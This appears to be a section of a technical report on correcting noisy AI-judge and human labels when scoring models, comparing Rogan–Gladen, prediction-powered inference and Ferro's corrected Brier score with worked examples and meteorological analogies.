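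If the judge flags a share p of responses, the average corrected score is [p·q0 − (1 − p)(1 − q0)] / J, which simplifies to (p + q0 − 1) / J (own derivation). With a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 95%, each flagged response counts as 1.12 harmful responses and each passed response as −0.06.

For any group of responses that receive the same forecast, the average of Ferro's score equals the ordinary Brier score with the Rogan–Gladen estimate in place of the true share (own derivation). Ferro's score is more general than the Rogan–Gladen estimate because it can be used to grade a safety classifier's probabilities as well as to count harms.

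Researchers already use the Rogan–Gladen correction on AI judges, with mixed results. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether two reviewers of a scientific paper had made the same criticism, with a sensitivity of 87.1% and a specificity of 96.8%. At those rates, the correction lowers a measured 5% to about 2% but leaves 20% unchanged (own calculation). *Addressing Benchmarking Gaps in Large Language Models for Health and Medicine* (2025) applies the correction to the hallucination rates of medical chatbots and uses 10,000 simulations to include uncertainty about the detector in the intervals. The correction failed for one catalog in *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), which checks whether AI systems recommend products that exist. Specificity for that catalog was estimated from three labels, and three of the four corrected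 rates were negative.

### How the interval widens as J falls

Suppose a safety test has 5,400 responses, of which 10% are truly harmful. Experts label a random 400 of them, and the evaluator uses those labels to estimate the judge's error rates. The judge alone labels the other 5,000. The table compares judges of different quality, each with sensitivity equal to its specificity.

| Sensitivity and specificity | J | Share flagged | Usual 95% interval | Corrected 95% interval |
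|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.9 | 14% | 13.0% to 15.0% | 7.4% to 12.6% |
| 90% | 0.8 | 18% | 16.9% to 19.1% | 6.1% to 13.9% |
| 80% | 0.6 | 26% | 24.8% to 27.2% | 3.2% to 16.8% |
| 70% | 0.4 | 34% | 32.7% to 35.3% | 0% to 21.7% |
| 60% | 0.2 | 42% | 40.6% to 43.4% | 0% to 35.0% |

*Own calculation with the variance formula of Lee and colleagues, without their small-sample adjustments. The corrected estimate is 10% in every row.*

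The usual intervals are narrow, and all exclude the true rate. The corrected intervals contain it but soon become too wide to be useful. Even for the best judge, about three quarters of the variance comes from uncertainty about specificity.

The evaluator could also ignore the judge and average the 400 expert labels, which would give an interval from 7.1% to 12.9%. Only the best judge in the table gives a narrower interval.

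### Adjusting the expert average

Prediction-powered inference (PPI), which Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced in 2023, starts from the expert average and uses the judge only to adjust it:

estimate = expert average + λ × (share flagged in the rest − share flagged in the gold set)

Suppose that, by chance, 12% of the 400 gold-set responses are harmful instead of 10%. A judge with 90% sensitivity and specificity would flag 19.6% of the gold set but only 18% of the rest, which suggests that the gold set has a higher share of harmful responses than the test as a whole. With λ = 1, the estimate falls from 12% to 10.4% (own calculation).

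If the gold set is a random sample, the two flagged shares differ only by chance, so any fixed λ gives the right answer on average, and the choice of λ affects only the precision. The original method uses λ = 1, and a refinement called PPI++ uses the λ that minimizes the variance. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) proves that the Rogan–Gladen estimator is the same formula with λ = 1/J. Rogan–Gladen therefore gives a worse judge more weight, whereas PPI++ gives a poor judge almost none.

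| J | Rogan–Gladen | PPI | PPI++ | Expert labels that would give the same precision as PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | ±2.6 | ±2.4 | ±1.9 | 910 |
| 0.8 | ±3.9 | ±3.2 | ±2.3 | 630 |
| 0.6 | ±6.8 | ±4.3 | ±2.7 | 470 |
| 0.4 | ±11.7 | ±5.0 | ±2.9 | 430 |
| 0.2 | ±25.0 | ±5.5 | ±2.9 | 410 |

*Own calculation of 95% margins in percentage points for the same test, using published variance formulas. The 400 expert labels alone give ±2.9.*

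Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that this order holds in general for yes/no labels. In large samples, PPI is always at least as precise as Rogan–Gladen, and PPI++ reaches the best precision possible. They also tested the methods on human votes between Claude Opus 4 and three other models. In each of 1,000 random splits, they used 10% of the votes as the gold set and had GPT-4o-mini or GPT-5.2 judge the rest. The judges were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. In three of the six combinations of judge and model pair, the raw judge's interval never contained the true win rate. Rogan–Gladen intervals always contained it but were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1. PPI++ intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should.

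That makes PPI++ clearly the best of the corrections, but it doesn't show that the judges were useful. Each gold set had only 41 to 49 votes, and averaging those votes without the judge would give an interval about 0.25 wide (own calculation).

Other work tries to make better use of weak judges. Shen and colleagues group responses by the judge's confidence and estimate a separate error rate for each group, which reduced mean squared error by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026), GPT-5.2's preferences matched human ones only 68% of the time, so the researchers trained a classifier to predict which comparisons the two would agree on. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) deals with platforms that use earlier votes to choose which models to compare next, whereas most earlier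 methods assume that past votes don't affect this choice.

Rogan–Gladen does have an advantage when the gold set comes from a different test. Suppose 30% of the gold responses are harmful but only 10% of the new ones, and the judge has a sensitivity and specificity of 90% on both. Rogan–Gladen correctly gives 10%, PPI gives 14%, and PPI++ gives about 19% if the evaluator tunes λ on the gold set (own calculation). An evaluator could therefore label one gold set and reuse it for every new model, but only if the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on every model's responses.

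### A correction that made the error worse

Fiedler tested this assumption on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice exam. Two small models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, answered questions in four subjects. Mistral Large and Gemma 4 31B then judged whether each model's reasoning, with the final answer removed, led to the correct option. Fiedler could check every estimate by treating accuracy under the answer key as the true value, although the key has some errors.

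A random third of the questions formed the gold set. For the shared correction, Fiedler estimated the judge's error rates from Qwen's answers alone and applied them to both models, as a developer might when adding a new model to an existing evaluation.

| Subject | Judge | True gap | Raw judge | Shared error rates | Separate error rates | PPI++ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | Mistral Large | +0.048 | −0.127 | −0.330 | −0.002 | +0.149 |
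| Biology | Gemma 4 31B | +0.048 | −0.115 | −0.218 | −0.066 | +0.137 |
| Mathematics | Mistral Large | +0.003 | −0.046 | −0.089 | −0.037 | −0.009 |
| Mathematics | Gemma 4 31B | +0.003 | −0.038 | −0.057 | −0.008 | −0.008 |
| Law | Mistral Large | +0.026 | +0.025 | +0.126 | −0.130 | +0.011 |
| Law | Gemma 4 31B | +0.026 | −0.040 | −0.081 | −0.056 | +0.010 |
| Engineering | Mistral Large | +0.012 | +0.093 | +0.208 | −0.073 | +0.044 |
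| Engineering | Gemma 4 31B | +0.012 | +0.012 | +0.029 | +0.023 | +0.055 |

*Gemma 3's accuracy minus Qwen 2.5's, from Fiedler. The two middle corrections use the Rogan–Gladen formula. The PPI++ column uses as many expert labels in total as the shared correction.*

In biology, Gemma 3 was truly better by 4.8 points. With Mistral Large as the judge, the raw scores put it 12.7 points behind, and the shared correction put it 33 points behind (95% interval 19 to 49). In all eight comparisons, the shared correction was further from the true difference than the raw score was.

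The biology result comes from differential error. Mistral Large rejected a quarter of Gemma 3's correct answers but almost none of Qwen's.

| | Gemma 3 | Qwen 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 76.6% | 71.8% |
| Correct answers the judge rejected | 25.4% | 1.2% |
| Wrong answers the judge accepted | 65.2% | 60.5% |
| Expected raw score | 72.4% | 88.0% |

*Error rates from Fiedler for Mistral Large on biology; the last row is an own calculation.*

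The actual raw scores were about 70% and 83%. They differ from the expected ones because the error rates come from one part of the questions and the scores from the other.

When two models share error rates, the specificity terms cancel and the corrected gap is the raw gap divided by J. Qwen's J was 0.38, so the correction multiplied the raw gap of −0.127 by about 2.6. Dividing by a positive J can't change the gap's sign, so a shared correction never reverses a wrong ranking, however many labels go into it.

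The judges did so badly partly because they weren't grading quite what the answer key records. A model can reach the right option through weak reasoning, and a judge who rejects that reasoning counts as wrong. Judges that see the whole response may do better, so the study is good evidence that a reversal can happen, but not of how often.

### Separate error rates and what they cost

Estimating error rates separately for each model removes the bias, but with a weak judge the Rogan–Gladen interval can be too wide to be useful. For biology with Mistral Large, it ran from −0.64 to +0.53. PPI++ was closer to the truth than the raw judge in six of the eight comparisons. It still overstated Gemma 3's lead in biology by about 0.1, and three of its four biology intervals, counting a version with twice the labels, excluded the true gap. This is probably due to an unlucky split, because PPI++ relies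 mostly on the expert labels when judges are this poor, and all four estimates drew on the same third of the questions.

Fiedler also gives a formula for the bias when an evaluator corrects one model's score with another model's error rates:

bias = [t·Δq1 − (1 − t)·Δq0] / J

Here Δq1 and Δq0 are the model's own sensitivity and specificity minus the borrowed ones, and J is the borrowed value. In an exam where most answers are correct, t is large, so differences in sensitivity matter most. In a safety test where harm is rare, almost all of the bias comes from the difference in specificity. In the earlier example, two models have true harm rates of 2% and 1%, and raters judge them with a specificity of 95% and 94% respectively. Correcting both scores with a specificity of 95% gives harm rates of 2.0% and 2.2%, so the safer model still looks worse (own calculation).

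A real safety test has a much larger difference in specificity. *Remembering More, Risking More* (2026) studies AI agents that keep a memory of earlier tasks. A judge graded the agents' responses with and without memory, and a human annotator checked 855 of each. Based on the published counts, the judge wrongly flagged about 4.6% of safe responses from agents without memory and 16.5% of those from agents with it.

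| | Unsafe without memory | Unsafe with memory | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels | 9.7% | 20.7% | 11 points |
| Judge | 13.4% | 33.6% | 20 points |
| Judge, corrected with pooled error rates | 3.7% | 26.7% | 23 points |

*Own calculation from rounded figures in *Remembering More, Risking More*.*

If the human labels are right, memory makes the agents less safe, but only by about half as much as the judge's labels suggest. Pooling the error rates makes the overstatement worse, as in the biology test. The paper describes its reported violation rate as an upper bound, which is reasonable because the judge misses so few violations.

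Separate gold sets require many labels. At 400 per model, a leaderboard with 20 models needs 8,000 expert labels, and every new model adds 400. Fiedler suggests first checking whether J differs between models. Finding a difference is strong evidence against sharing error rates, but failing to find one is only weak evidence that sharing is safe. In mathematics, with about 430 labeled answers per model, the interval for Mistral Large's difference in J (−0.25 to +0.02) included zero, yet the shared correction still gave a wrong answer with high confidence. In a safety test, detecting a one-point difference in specificity around 95% would take about 3,650 harmless responses from each model (own calculation).

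Meteorologists have the same difficulty when errors in the reference are related to the forecast. A day barely above the record is easy to misclassify and also tends to get a forecast near 50%. *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models* (Wessel, Spuler and colleagues, 2026) therefore replaces Ferro's basic formula with a version from *Uncertainties in the observational reference* (Ramon, Lledó and colleagues, 2023), in which the error rates depend on the forecast. The resulting score is no longer proper, however, because changing the stated probability also changes the error rates in the correction.

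For 2022, the reference dataset ERA5 contained 622,799 record-breaking temperatures and HRES-fc0 contained 795,818, but only 317,268 were in both. The AI ensembles led in predicting records when scored against HRES-fc0, but trailed at three days ahead when scored against ERA5. When Wessel and colleagues used the corrected score, the ensembles led with either dataset as the reference, as they did against weather stations, which neither AI model had trained on directly. That agreement is reassuring because the correction treats the disagreement between the datasets as random, which it may not be.

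### Correcting scores for flipped preferences

Correcting the score and adding noise to the forecast also work for reward models that give the probability that one response is better than another. Suppose each pair has one truly better response and a random 20% of the labels are flipped, so J = 0.6. Reward models A and B both pick the better response in 95% of pairs, but A always assigns its choice a probability of 95%, while B always assigns 80%.

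| Method | Brier score of A | Brier score of B | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scored against the truth | 0.048 | 0.070 | A |
| Scored against the noisy labels | 0.210 | 0.178 | B |
| Ferro's corrected score | 0.048 | 0.070 | A |
| Probabilities passed through the label noise | 0.177 | 0.185 | A |

*Own calculation of expected scores; lower is better.*

The noisy labels match each model's choice only 77% of the time, so B scores better because it understates its confidence. Ferro's formula removes this advantage. So does the other method, which converts each stated probability into the probability of the recorded label, as with the tornado reports. A's 95% becomes 77%, which exactly matches the observed rate, and B's 80% becomes 68%.

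For the Brier score, both methods always rank models in the same order. On every pair, the difference between two models' scores under the second method is J² times the difference under the first, so a significance test also gives the same result (own derivation). Only the first method, Ferro's, allows fair comparisons across benchmarks with different noise levels. The second has an advantage when the flip rate varies between pairs and the evaluator knows how it varies, because it gives the noisiest pairs the least weight.

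Machine-learning researchers already use both methods to train classifiers on noisy labels. Natarajan and colleagues published the corrected version in 2013, and Patrini and colleagues later compared it, as "backward" correction, with the second method, "forward" correction. Forward correction is safer for training with log loss, because a model that has memorized a recorded label can push the backward-corrected loss toward minus infinity as its probability for that label approaches 1. Using either method to score reward-model benchmarks is this report's proposal and needs testing on real preference data.

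Prediction-powered methods have also reached preference training. Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, combine a few human labels with many AI labels. They point out that unbiased methods can't become more precise than the number of human labels allows, so theirs accepts some bias. At each training step, the weight on the human correction is roughly

a = B² / (B² + S/n)

where B is the bias of the AI labels' training signal, n is the number of human labels and S/n is the noise left after using the AI labels. If the squared bias and the noise are equal, the correction gets half its full weight. In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, this worked better than earlier methods when human labels were scarce. A developer can reasonably make that trade if the trained model improves. It is harder to justify for a published harm rate, because readers will take the figure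 and its interval at face value.

### When a single flip rate is wrong

Raters make more mistakes on close pairs than on clear ones. Suppose a benchmark has equal numbers of each, with 5% of labels flipped on clear pairs and 35% on close ones, and the evaluator corrects all scores using the average flip rate of 20%. A reward model picks the better response in 80% of the close pairs and correctly reports 80% confidence. The labels match its choice 59% of the time, which the correction raises to 65%, so the model would score better if it reported 65%. On clear pairs, a model that is right 98% of the time appears to be right 122% of the time (own calculation). Separate flip rates for clear and close pairs would fix this, but estimating them takes several labels per pair.

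The correction also fails if the reward model has learned the labels' mistakes. Suppose 5% of labels are wrong, and a model with a true accuracy of 90% agrees with 78% of the wrong ones, the rate for Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B in Land and Bikel's audit. Its measured accuracy is 92.8%. Correcting for random flips raises this to 97.6%, because the formula treats the wrong labels as having lowered the model's score when they raised it (own calculation).

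Correction causes a deeper problem when the minority labels aren't mistakes. Suppose 60% of users prefer to be told to put a loan to their brother in writing, and 40% find that advice insulting. If the evaluator treats the 40% as flipped labels, a reward model that is certain everyone prefers the advice gets a perfect corrected score of 0, while one that correctly predicts the 60–40 split gets 0.16. Without the correction, they get 0.40 and 0.24, so the second model scores better (own calculation). If the goal is to predict what users want, the evaluator shouldn't correct for their disagreement.

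However, users sometimes click the wrong button. It makes sense to correct for these errors using a flip rate estimated from repeated questions, as Gordon and colleagues did for toxic comments.

### Which methods carry over

AI researchers have so far taken their published corrections mostly from epidemiology and statistics, even where meteorologists use the same mathematics. They haven't adopted Bessac and Naveau's score, which averages over the likely true values. An evaluator could use the Dawid–Skene model to estimate the probability that each label is right, then average the score over the cases where the label is right and where it is wrong. But any errors that the judges share would carry over into the score.

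| Method in meteorology | Counterpart in AI evaluation | Assumption it needs | Has anyone tested the assumption in AI? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ferro's corrected score for yes/no events | Rogan–Gladen correction of a judge's scores | The judge has the same error rates on the gold set and on every model | Yes, and it was often false | Published |
| Error rates that depend on the forecast | Separate gold set for each model | The gold set is a random sample of that model's responses | Not needed if the evaluator samples at random | Published |
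| Ferro's corrected Brier score | Corrected scores for reward models and safety classifiers | Flip rates are known and unrelated to the model's mistakes | Partly; audits found a reward model that shares label errors | Published for training; own proposal for benchmarks |
| Adding observation noise to forecasts | Passing a model's probabilities through the label noise | Same as for the corrected Brier score | Partly, as above | Published for training; own proposal for benchmarks |
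| Averaging the score over the likely truth | Weighting both possible labels by their estimated probability | The estimated probabilities are right for each kind of item | No | Own proposal |
| Triple collocation | Latent-class models for three or more judges | The judges make unrelated errors | Yes, and it was false for the AI judges tested | Published |
| Adjusting forecasts to a rain gauge's scale | Scoring predictions against the spread of raters' answers, weighted to match users | Raters in each group resemble the users in that group | No | Parts published; own proposal as a combination |
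| Checking forecasts against weather stations | Checking AI judges against people | People don't share the judge's errors | Partly; people share errors with one another, though less than AI judges do | Published |
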